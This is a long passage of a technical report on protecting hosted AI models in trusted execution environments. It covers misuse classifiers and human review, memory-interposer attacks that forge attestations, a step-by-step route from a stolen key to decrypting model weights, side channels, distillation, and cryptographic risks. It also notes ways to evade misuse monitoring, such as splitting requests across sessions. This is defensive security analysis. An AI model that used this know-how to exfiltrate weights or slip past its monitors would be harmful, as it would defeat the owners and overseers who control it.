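Companies already run automatic checks inside the protected system. Google's service examines each response for policy violations and copyrighted material, and Meta uses a separate TEE to check message summaries. A check that only blocks answers doesn't have to send any information out of the protected system. But the company then won't know which users to ban, and a determined user can keep rephrasing a blocked request.

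Apple has prepared a partial solution. The longer-lived token in each request would let Apple block an abuser without learning the person's name, although Apple says it doesn't yet use the token this way. Dittmar and colleagues warn that the missing signature check could let people evade such a block. The same token also reduces privacy because it lets a server link an innocent user's requests.

Gloria Z argues that privacy and misuse prevention are compatible if the TEE forces every request through safety classifiers. The classifiers would send suspicious conversations to a second private system, which would decide what to do. Only limited records would leave the two systems.

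An example with invented numbers shows why the second system matters. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily conversations are dangerous, and the first classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If human reviewers received them all, about 99% of what they read would be private and harmless. If the second system confirmed 90% of the flagged dangerous conversations and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 81 dangerous conversations and about 100 innocent ones.

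OpenAI has described a similar plan for its own private service, in which automated systems look for misuse and only serious cases may reach a small team of human reviewers. That team would become an obvious target for a government, which could demand whatever the reviewers receive or press the company to add new subjects to the list of serious cases.

Users would therefore need to verify what can leave the TEE and why. Verifying what can leave is feasible because the company can publish the code that writes the reports, fix the reports' format and size, and include that code in the measurement. A user's device can then refuse to connect to any server that might send out more.

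Verifying the reason for a report is much harder. Limiting the report's size doesn't help, because a government needs only a one-bit flag linked to an account to learn who has been discussing a planned protest. Users would have to know what triggers the flag, but the company has good reason to keep its classifiers secret, because attackers could practise evading them. Publishing a classifier's hash would let users see that it has changed, but not whether it now detects bomb recipes or criticism of a minister.

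Before the log accepts a classifier's hash, independent reviewers in several countries could examine the classifier confidentially and check whether it flags draft news articles, legal advice or political arguments. However, a classifier trained to react to one secret phrase might pass this review. The TEE could also sign and publish the number of reports in each category. These counts would reveal a sudden expansion in reporting even if the law forbade the company to mention it, but they would not reveal an order aimed at a few people.

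Some misuse would escape these checks. A person can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions across many sessions, and a server that doesn't retain conversations can't connect them. Keeping conversations in the TEE for longer would help, but it would also give attackers a store of them to target. Investigators also couldn't search old conversations after discovering a new kind of attack.

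A company can reduce this risk by limiting what its private service offers. It could leave out the most dangerous capabilities, or reserve them for people a separate organisation has vetted. Gloria Z suggests that the TEE could check a signed permission, so the company wouldn't have to link a person's identity to their prompts.

Protecting the weights also helps with monitoring. As Gloria Z points out, an attestation from one machine doesn't rule out that the host is running another without safety checks. In the example data centre, the model owner can release the key to the weights only to a loader that includes the checks, so a host without the weights would have no unmonitored copy to run.

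## Defending a server against people who can touch it

A technician in the example data centre may have a lawful reason to open any server in the building. The approvers abroad, the public log and the key-release service all rely on attestations signed by a chip, so a technician who can forge an attestation can get past all three. In September and October 2025, two teams of researchers showed that the equipment needed to do this costs less than $1,000.

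### Three attacks on server memory

Each attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of memory, and the newest servers use DDR5.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
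| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted traffic |
| Main result | A key that signs attestations | Reading and writing inside SGX enclaves | A key that signs attestations for a fully updated Intel machine |

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers used the stolen key to forge attestations, which Intel's verification software accepted. They tried the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. On Secret's test network, a forged attestation let them obtain the seed that protects the network's confidential data. This is very close to what a model owner fears, because a working key-release system released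 its main secret to an unprotected machine.

Battering RAM is an active attack that uses a device that behaves normally while the server starts. Its designers told The Hacker News (2025) that flipping a switch then makes the device send protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. Intel and AMD had added start-up checks after the same researchers' 2024 attack, BadRAM, but the device passes them because it waits until they are over. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind the work, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

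TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for AI because it works against TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP, which protect the virtual machines that control confidential GPUs. Earlier work put the cost of recording memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, which a host operator already does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, while a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives it as three minutes.

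The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest status, so installing patches would not have helped. They then used the key to sign a TDX attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users.

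The result for AMD is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential VM, but those keys belong to the customer's software, not the chip. Intel's design is more exposed because it holds the attestation key in main memory, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from an older AMD generation, EPYC Milan.

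### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

These processors encrypt each 16-byte block of memory using a key K, the block's address a and the data m:

C = E(K, a, m)

K stays the same until the server restarts. Writing the same data to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext C.

Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret code, one after another, to a single address, and an eavesdropper records the ciphertexts 8F, 21, 8F and 60. Without knowing the key, the eavesdropper can tell that the first and third digits are equal. If the eavesdropper also knows that a 4 written there earlier produced the ciphertext 21, the second digit must be 4. With enough known cases, the eavesdropper can build a dictionary for that address and read everything the program writes to it.

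Software that signs messages repeats itself in this way. For each signature it picks a secret number k, and to save time it looks up ready-made results in a small table, using a few bits of k at each step. Chuang and colleagues recognised the table entries by their ciphertexts and so recovered k. In ECDSA, the type of signature involved, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

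s = (h + rd) / k (mod n)

Here h is a hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the signing key. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get

d = (sk − h) / r (mod n)

so one signature is enough to reveal the key. For example, with n = 11, h = 2, r = 5, s = 7 and k = 4, the key is (28 − 2) / 5, which is 3 modulo 11.

Model weights leak much less this way. A 16-byte block holds 16 eight-bit weights, so most blocks are different, and the loader usually needs to write each block only once. According to Intel (2026), its encryption keeps data confidential from someone who sees each ciphertext only once. A recording device therefore threatens the weights mainly by exposing the keys that protect them. On SGX, Battering RAM is a more direct threat because it gives the attacker decrypted data.

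Intel suggests that software can mix fresh random values into sensitive data each time it writes that data, which takes extra memory. The loader's author could do this for the loader's keys, which are small. Only Intel can do it for the software that signs attestations, and that alone would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from Secret's enclave without using the attestation key. They could use that private key to obtain the network's master key.

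The older SGX on personal computers resisted these attacks because its ciphertext changed with every write. Intel dropped this feature on servers when it raised the memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

### From a stolen signing key to the weights

In the example data centre, the attack could go as follows:

1. A technician takes one server out of service, and the host extracts its attestation key.
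2. The host sets up an ordinary server with no TEE and asks the key-release service for the weights' key.
3. The service sends a fresh random number. The host writes a false attestation containing that number, the measurement of the approved loader and a public key of its own, and signs it with the stolen key.
4. For the GPU, the host passes on evidence from a genuine one in another machine.
5. The service finds nothing wrong and returns the data key, which the host uses to decrypt its copy of the weights.

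The one-time number doesn't help, because the host can sign a new attestation at any time. Comparing builds of the loader and sending weights only to the GPU that the loader has checked don't help either, because the loader never runs.

A list of approved processors helps only partly. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so the service would refuse a key from an unlisted chip. But the host physically controls every listed chip. After extracting a key from one, the host can decrypt the weights in another building or country, and the owner's log records a routine release to an approved machine.

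The host could also skip the forgery and attack the genuine server. If the host reads the loader's temporary private key while the key is in use, it can decrypt the service's reply, which it has recorded on its own network. This is an inference from the attack on Secret's enclave, but the method would also apply to AMD machines.

### What the researchers showed on NVIDIA GPUs

Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They then ran two applications outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. Both applications were built with dstack; one was a notebook for running code and the other was a chat interface for a language model.

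They reached this result using Intel's key, without needing to break the GPU. In the account Schneier quotes, TEE.fail defeats the protections of "all three chipmakers", which is too strong for NVIDIA if it means that someone extracted a GPU's signing key or read its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports the researchers' explanation that NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the confidential VM as its trust anchor.

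The claim that an attacker could steal a model's weights is also an inference, but a strong one, because a key-release service makes the same checks that the two applications passed, and WireTap had already obtained a real secret with a forged attestation. A planner should treat confidential GPUs on current Intel servers as exposed to anyone who can open the server.

### The chip makers' position

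Intel, AMD and NVIDIA consider these attacks outside the protection their products promise. Intel (2025) wrote that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption hardware. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's 2026 reference design also excludes physical attacks.

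Schneier objects that secure enclaves, or trusted execution environments (TEEs), should protect against people with physical access. The chip makers can reply that they said years earlier that physical attacks were excluded, and Intel cites a 2021 paper. Both points are fair, but Schneier's matters more here. Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, and the exclusion leaves those services without that protection. An owner whose model runs on servers abroad is in the same position, and RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that withstands physical attack.

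Hardware sold in 2026 has not closed the gap. Intel's April 2026 paper rates its protection against physical attackers as follows:

| Physical attack | Standard mode | Integrity mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading memory | Partial | Partial |
| Altering memory | None | Partial |
| Putting back old contents | None | None |

Integrity mode, available since the fifth generation of Xeon processors, stores a short check code with each piece of memory. Intel says it gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't prevent ciphertexts from repeating, so it would not stop a device that only records them. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that it was unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

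The rack-wide protection that NVIDIA promotes for its Rubin generation doesn't by itself mean the CPUs' memory resists an interposer. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

### One server in five thousand

Every server holds the same weights, so an attacker needs only one. If each of N servers has a chance p of undetected tampering in a year, and the servers' risks are independent, the chance that at least one falls is

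1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 5,000 servers and an assumed rate of 0.1%, this probability is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The table shows other cases, including the 104 servers of the example data centre.

| Servers | 0.1% a year each | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 104 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% | 4.9% |

Nobody has measured the true rate, and undetected tampering is hard to count. The formula is more useful for working out how low the rate must be. To keep the combined yearly risk for 5,000 servers below 1%, each server's yearly risk must be below about one in 500,000. No owner could confirm a rate that low from experience. Risk also builds up over time. At 0.1% per server per year, the example data centre's yearly risk of 9.9% becomes about 41% over five years.

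Treating each server's risk as independent can overstate or understate the overall risk. Suppose the 5,000 servers are in ten data centres, and that tampering always affects all 500 servers in a building. Each server's risk is still 0.1%, but there are ten separate chances of a loss instead of 5,000, so the risk of losing the weights falls from 99.3% to 1.0%.

A government order is this kind of shared risk, and using fewer servers doesn't reduce it. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government orders the example data centre's owner to open a machine, the total risk when combined with the independent risk is 14.4% at the 0.1% rate, 6.0% at 0.01% and 5.1% at 0.001%. Better locks and fewer servers can bring the total close to 5% but not below it.

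Spreading the fleet over more countries increases the risk of a state order. With ten countries, each with an independent 5% chance of issuing an order in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one is about 40%. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators affects correctness and secrecy differently. It makes a wrong answer easier to catch, because one honest operator can expose it, but each additional operator that holds a secret could also leak it.

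### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, several services began checking who has custody of a machine as well as what software it runs. The table rates the main defences separately against one dishonest technician and against a data centre whose owner is under state orders.

| Defence | Dishonest technician | Owner under orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement by the data centre | Blocks machines elsewhere, not an attack inside | Fails |
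| Registry with outside witnesses | Same, but outsiders check the claim | Reliable only on the day of the visit |
| Binding the virtual machine to the data centre | Blocks relayed evidence, not an attack inside | Fails |
| Two-person access | Works unless both collude | Fails if both are local staff |
| Inspection by outsiders | Finds devices left in place | Misses a short attack, but a refused visit is a warning |
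| Enclosure that erases keys | Works against most attempts | May work, if somebody else built and sealed it |

A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who controls a given machine. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, uses an identity number that already accompanies each Intel server's attestation. The owner signs a statement linking its name to that number, and the verifier checks that the number in the attestation matches. Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking endorsements, according to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026).

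Bronk and colleagues, who work for Intel, acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer and that the format provides no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses otherwise. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes how a data centre operator could exploit this by removing an endorsed machine from the building. The machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

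Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to AMD and Arm chips as well as Intel's. An organisation can itself revoke a machine. Checking an endorsement adds about five milliseconds. But the threat model excludes attackers who can reach machines inside the endorsing organisation, which is the case that matters here. AMD's own scheme uses a special signing key to tie an attestation to one cloud company, but it's meant for cloud providers.

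The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies on several organisations instead of one signer. Its members keep a joint registry recording where each chip is. Before a machine is added, human witnesses confirm that the hardware is where the provider says it is, and a majority of members must vote for it. The alliance has also planned a level with cryptographic checks and another with continuous monitoring, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found only the witness level in operation. A government would find it harder to corrupt foreign witnesses than a local signer, but it could tamper with the hardware after the witnesses leave.

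The planned cryptographic level, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), binds a confidential virtual machine (VM) to a known data centre. Many servers contain a TPM, a security chip that records what software the machine started and signs the record. The data centre certifies its TPMs. The VM's measurements partly overlap with the TPM's record, so a verifier can compare the two and reject evidence that comes from different machines. When a customer rents a whole server, the method also verifies the hypervisor, which Intel's endorsements don't cover.

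Rezabek and colleagues assume that concern for its reputation will keep the data centre from attacking its own machines. *Attestable Audit* similarly advises running TEEs with a third party that has no incentive to cheat, such as a large cloud company. But an operator under state orders can sign truthful endorsements and certify genuine TPMs while a government engineer opens the server.

A model owner can still benefit from Intel's scheme, because the endorsements don't have to be signed by the machine's owner. In the example data centre, the model owner's inspectors could sign them and make them last a week. Somebody might have extracted a chip's key before the server arrived, though. Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, asked whether a physical audit followed by locking the machine could rule this out. An audit probably can't, since recording memory traffic may not leave a mark on the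 chip. However, Intel's factory reset gives the platform a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer match. The inspectors should therefore check the server, reset it, endorse the new identity and then seal the machine.

### Two people and a visitor

Two-person access requires a second person to be present whenever someone opens a server. If each technician independently has a 0.1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that both accept is one in a million. An order to their employer would apply to both technicians, so if the chance of such an order is 5%, the rule does not reduce that risk.

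The two-person rule is more useful if the second person works for the model owner and comes from abroad. The government can bar that person from the room or arrest them, but either would warn the owner, who can then stop releasing keys. The owner would have to treat the person's absence as an alarm even if the data centre offered an innocent explanation.

Inspectors who visit occasionally will probably miss a 15-minute attack. If they spend one hour on site at a random time in a 30-day month, the chance that the visit overlaps with the attack is 75 minutes out of 43,200, or about 0.17%. They are more likely to find a device left in place, especially if they have photographs of the inside of each server and numbered seals on the case.

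Constant monitoring also makes it harder to fit an interposer undetected. Memory modules normally can't be removed from a running server, so fitting an interposer usually means shutting the server down. The owner could have each server send a signed message every minute and require an inspection before releasing a key to any server that has been silent for more than a few minutes. Crashed servers would stay out of service until an inspector came, which a fleet with some spare capacity could tolerate. These measures would not detect an interposer fitted before the first inspection, so that inspection has to be thorough.

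Nuclear inspectors have long worked in buildings whose owners may want to deceive them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to monitor these sites. When Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, the agency knew at once but could not prevent it. Enriching uranium takes long enough for other governments to react to such a warning, but a model's owner may have only minutes to react when its weights are stolen. Monitoring therefore protects the model only if losing the monitoring signal automatically stops the release of decryption keys. Even then, servers that are already running still hold the weights.

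### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small computers that erase their secrets when someone tries to open them. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such devices, requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction. A fine mesh of wires around the circuit can do this, because cutting or shorting a wire triggers erasure.

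This defence depends less than any of the others on the loyalty of the people in the building. The circuit reacts the same way to a drill whether a thief or a police engineer is using it. It would also work at night or after the government had expelled the inspectors.

Building such an enclosure around an AI server is much harder than building one around a hardware security module. A module can be the size of an expansion card, while a server with eight current GPUs can use more than 10 kilowatts and needs large openings for air or coolant. The server's parts also fail more often, and every repair would require opening the enclosure, erasing everything and having trusted staff reseal it. If a vibration set off the alarm on many servers, the service would stop. A data centre could cause such alarms deliberately to pressure the model owner.

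The enclosure also needs its own secret key, which it erases along with the weights and their key. It can't erase the processor's attestation key, which comes from secrets built into the chip. An attacker could let one server wipe its memory and then extract the attestation key from its processor. The key-release service should therefore require signatures from both the enclosure and the processor, so that a forged Intel attestation is not enough once the enclosure has erased its key. The seal has to surround the processor and all its memory, because a separate security card could keep signing for a server that somebody had opened.

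A state may also be able to buy identical enclosures and practise on them until it finds a way in. The model owner can make this harder by varying the design and keeping the enclosures off the open market. The owner should also have them built outside the host country and sealed by its own staff, because data centre staff could leave a gap when sealing them.

A longer-term approach is to make the processor resist tampering. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that regenerate a signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the signing chip alone as a four-year programme and says a complete TEE still needs a feasibility study.

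## Finding faults and leaks that need no physical access

An administrator in the example data centre can also attack without touching the hardware, through the hypervisor, the firmware and the network. Such an attack leaves no broken seal for an inspector to find. Updates fix some of these weaknesses, but others last as long as the model is worth stealing.

| Weakness | What a compelled administrator could gain | Does an update fix it? |
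| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up tables that the host supplies | Its own code inside the virtual machine, and so the weights and prompts | Yes, and the model owner can install it |
| Faults in the processor's isolation | Control of the virtual machine, or a false attestation | Usually, but the host has to install it |
| A chip's identity secret, once extracted | False attestations from that chip | No |
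| Exposed control data on the way to the GPU | The timing and order of the GPU's work, and perhaps some control over it | Probably |
| The size and timing of messages | The subject of a conversation | Partly |
| The model's answers | Training material for an imitation | No |
| Stored ciphertext | The weights, if a key or cipher fails later | No |

### Host-supplied tables that run inside the guest

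When a computer starts, its firmware passes the operating system a set of tables describing the hardware. The tables follow a standard called ACPI and can contain small programs, which the core of the operating system runs with full privileges. In a confidential virtual machine (VM), the host supplies the tables.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi et al., 2025) showed that a malicious cloud provider can use such a program to run arbitrary code inside a customer's confidential VM. Memory encryption doesn't stop this, because the processor decrypts memory for the VM's own operating system. Attestation doesn't stop it either if the measurement leaves out the tables, because the key-release service would still receive a valid report of the approved loader on a genuine chip and send the key.

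Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reports that Contrast, a tool for running software in confidential VMs, was vulnerable on AMD's SEV-SNP but not on Intel's TDX, where the start-up firmware includes the tables in the measurements. This protects an owner only if the owner's release policy checks the measurement that covers the tables.

Contrast's developers fixed the flaw with a sandbox. The host's program still runs, but the sandbox looks up each memory address the program tries to use and refuses access to private pages. The researchers had built a similar sandbox, which stopped the attack on 18 cloud VM configurations across AMD and Intel processors. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposed the same check for the Linux kernel in April. The kernel is part of the software image that the owner builds and measures, so the owner can apply this fix without waiting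 for the host or the chip maker.

### Faults in the processor's isolation

The owner has less control over flaws in the processor itself. AMD's Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from tampering with a VM's memory, but the table is not fully protected while the chip is setting it up. Schlüter and Shinde exploited this gap in *RMPocalypse* (2025) on every AMD processor generation that supported SEV-SNP (Zen 3, 4 and 5). A host that corrupts the table during setup can defeat all of SEV-SNP's confidentiality guarantees. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich attacked the same table by misconfiguring the network inside the chip that carries memory traffic. AMD responded to both attacks with firmware updates.

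A joint review of TDX 1.5 that Google and Intel published in February 2026 found five vulnerabilities. The most serious was in live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine. A hostile host could have changed the VM's settings during the move and turned on debugging, which exposes the VM's memory. Intel has fixed this, but an owner that doesn't need live migration should still refuse any VM that permits it, so that the owner's security doesn't depend on that complicated software.

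Performance counters can also leak secrets. These registers count events such as memory accesses so that engineers can tune software. If a count depends on a key, someone who reads the counter often enough can work out parts of the key. TELESCOPE, another 2026 attack on TDX, reads the counters of a neighbouring core to extract data the VM has encrypted.

The host installs the server's firmware, so a compelled administrator can leave out all these fixes. The key-release service can refuse keys to a machine that attests to old firmware, but this doesn't help if a state finds a flaw before the chip maker does, because the latest firmware is then still vulnerable.

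An extracted identity secret, such as the one researchers obtained from AMD's older Milan processors, is worse because anyone who has it can derive the chip's attestation keys for every firmware version, including future ones. An owner can't tell which Milan chips have had their secrets extracted, so it should exclude the whole generation.

### Looking inside NVIDIA's protection

NVIDIA's GPUs are difficult to check because outsiders can't inspect most of their protection. The IBM and Ohio State researchers who scanned the H100's registers extended that work in 2026. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, examines the traffic between a confidential VM and an H100 in a server with AMD processors.

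The researchers added code to NVIDIA's open-source driver that recorded each exchange with the GPU. They also copied the contents of the shared memory to see what a hostile host could read. To study the closed-source parts, they replaced software libraries with modified versions that reported when they ran, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They identified six data paths.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host could learn or change |
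| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the GPU's control processor | Set-up and management commands | The progress of each call, and possibly the order in which calls run |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The driver's own data | The size of large transfers, from how long they take |
| Fault reports | Errors in GPU programs | When a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Some unprotected queue data and completion signals |
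| Memory wiping | Commands that erase freed memory | When wiping happens, and the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and the programs that process them | Unknown |

On the first path, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the surrounding information readable, including the markers that record which command comes next. Gu and colleagues concluded that a host could change those markers to repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though it couldn't read them.

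The timing leak on the second path is small. The researchers logged 4,394 transfers over one VM's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so an observer could learn roughly how much data moved.

Memory wiping matters more for the weights. The GPU checks a signature on each wiping command, so the host can't alter it, but nothing protects the signal that reports completion. A false signal might lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it has been. This is an inference, because the researchers did not recover any data this way.

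The model reaches the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source system for running programs on its GPUs. The researchers could see CUDA collect encryption keys but could not see it use them, so they could only infer that it must encrypt weights and user data before they cross the link. In this study, the most thorough by outsiders, they found faults mainly in management traffic and could not confirm that the path model owners care about most is protected. They also tested only a single GPU with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and newer versions may behave differently.

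The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommended encrypting the remaining control data and either making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. They describe no fixes in their main text, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA which driver and firmware versions fix each problem. The buyer should also ask what the 1,042 registers that still return values are for.

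### Bit flips in GPU memory

Reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025 a University of Toronto team demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, and ruined a neural network's accuracy by flipping a single bit. Attacks published in 2026, also on GDDR6 cards, corrupted the tables that control which program may use which part of GPU memory.

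The GPUs in the example data centre use a different type of memory, HBM. The Toronto team got no bit flips on an A100, which also uses HBM, and thought that the error correction inside newer chips such as the H100 would probably mask single flips. HBM may still be vulnerable, because a different access pattern might flip several bits at once.

The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. In a confidential deployment, the VM has the whole GPU to itself, so an administrator would first have to break into the VM, and could then read the weights without flipping any bits. Rowhammer would become a real concern if the owner let several customers run their own programs on one GPU.

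### What timing, size and memory access reveal

Encryption hides a message's content but not its timing or length. Chatbots usually send an answer one token at a time, as the model generates it. If each message consists of a token plus a fixed 40 bytes of overhead, messages of 43, 48 and 41 bytes contain tokens of three, eight and one characters. A long enough series of lengths and delays may be distinctive enough to help identify the answer.

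In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise, from encrypted traffic alone, whether a conversation was about a chosen subject such as money laundering. They tested the classifiers on 28 language models and estimated how well they would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject. For many of the models, the classifier found 5–20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

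The example data centre's host can do this without touching a server, because all the traffic crosses its network. A government could train a classifier to recognise discussion of a banned party. Attestation and memory encryption do not prevent the leak, because it occurs after the answer has left the protected machine.

Microsoft's researchers tried padding messages with random data, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy messages. Each reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. A stricter remedy is to send messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate. If the loader sent 1,024 bytes every half second, an answer that took 20 seconds would use about 41 kilobytes, far less than a web page. The host would learn only how long the answer took, and the loader could round that up. Users would notice slightly jerkier text.

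The host can also observe which parts of memory a VM uses. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor assigns the VM's memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and can detect when the VM accesses a given page, even though it can't read the page's contents. If a model runs on a CPU and represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, each token's entry fills two whole pages of a large table. Anyone who sees which of these pages the VM reads can then tell which tokens are in the prompt.

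On a GPU server, this table is normally in GPU memory, where the hypervisor cannot observe it, although the program that splits text into tokens still runs on the CPU. A CPU-only deployment does not require trusting a GPU maker but is more exposed to this leak. The loader can hide which entry it needs by reading the whole table for every token. A table for a 128,000-token vocabulary is about one gigabyte, and reading it at 100 gigabytes per second takes 10 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for a short prompt but adds up to 10 seconds for 1,000 tokens unless the loader looks them all up in a single pass.

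These leaks are a much smaller danger to the weights. In 2020 and 2021, researchers reconstructed models by recording traffic on unprotected memory and PCIe links, but Gu and colleagues note that encrypting both links makes this harder. The order and duration of the GPU's work could still reveal something about the model's architecture, such as the number of layers.

### Copying a model from its answers

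A hosted model has to send its answers out of the protected machine, and anyone who receives enough of them can train another model to give similar ones, a technique called distillation. Distillation can transfer valuable skills for a small fraction of what they cost to develop, though it doesn't recover the weights and the copy is usually weaker than the original.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass as busy customers. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 16 billion tokens and cost about $240,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million.

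A government that controls the host may not need fraudulent accounts, because it can ask local companies with real accounts to submit the questions. The example data centre could also supply the answers quickly. If each of its 104 servers produces 5,000 tokens a second (an assumed figure), they could generate 16 billion tokens in under nine hours.

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this. At four bytes per token, the 16 billion tokens come to 64 gigabytes of ordinary text, which a busy service sends out anyway. The owner can have the loader cap the number of tokens per customer and per site. The owner can also withhold the probabilities the model assigns to alternative words, because an imitator can learn more from them than from the text.

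Hiding prompts from the AI company makes imitation harder to detect. Anthropic could look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers asking for the same type of reasoning. A company that can't read prompts would have to run that check inside the TEE, and if users are also anonymous, it can't easily tell which requests belong together. A company that fears imitation more than surveillance may prefer to keep requests linked to accounts.

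### Encrypted files that outlast their protection

The host can indefinitely keep its copy of the encrypted weights and recordings of everything that crossed its network, including the messages that delivered the decryption key. Both become readable if someone later breaks the cryptography that protected them.

This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by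 mid-2027.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same move. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and omits RSA, an older system. From this, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the common 256-bit curves, including P-256 and X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can confirm this.

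US agencies said the threat was not "immediate and widespread" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda points out that this wording would fit an attack that is already possible but that few organisations can afford. An intelligence service that wants a frontier model's weights may be able to afford it.

Confidential inference uses cryptography in several places, and a failure would have different consequences in each.

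| Part of the design | Typical method | Result of a break | What the announcement implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures on attestations | P-256 at Intel; P-384 at AMD and NVIDIA | Anyone can forge a genuine-looking machine | Possibly serious for Intel, if Valsorda is right |
| Key exchange that delivers the weights' key | Often X25519 or P-256 | Old recordings reveal the key | Switch before sending any more keys |
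| Encryption of the weights and of CPU memory | AES | The stored file or the memory becomes readable | Nothing about AES |

#### Signatures

On an elliptic curve, the public key Q is calculated from the private key d and a fixed point G as

Q = dG

Calculating a public key Q from its private key d is easy, but finding d from Q on a good 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Intel's root certificate, which anchors every TDX attestation, contains a P-256 public key that anyone can download. Anyone who found a shortcut for computing the matching private key could certify nonexistent Intel chips from anywhere in the world. A list of approved processors limits the use of a key stolen with an interposer, but it would not stop this attack, because the forger could issue a false certificate for a processor on the list.

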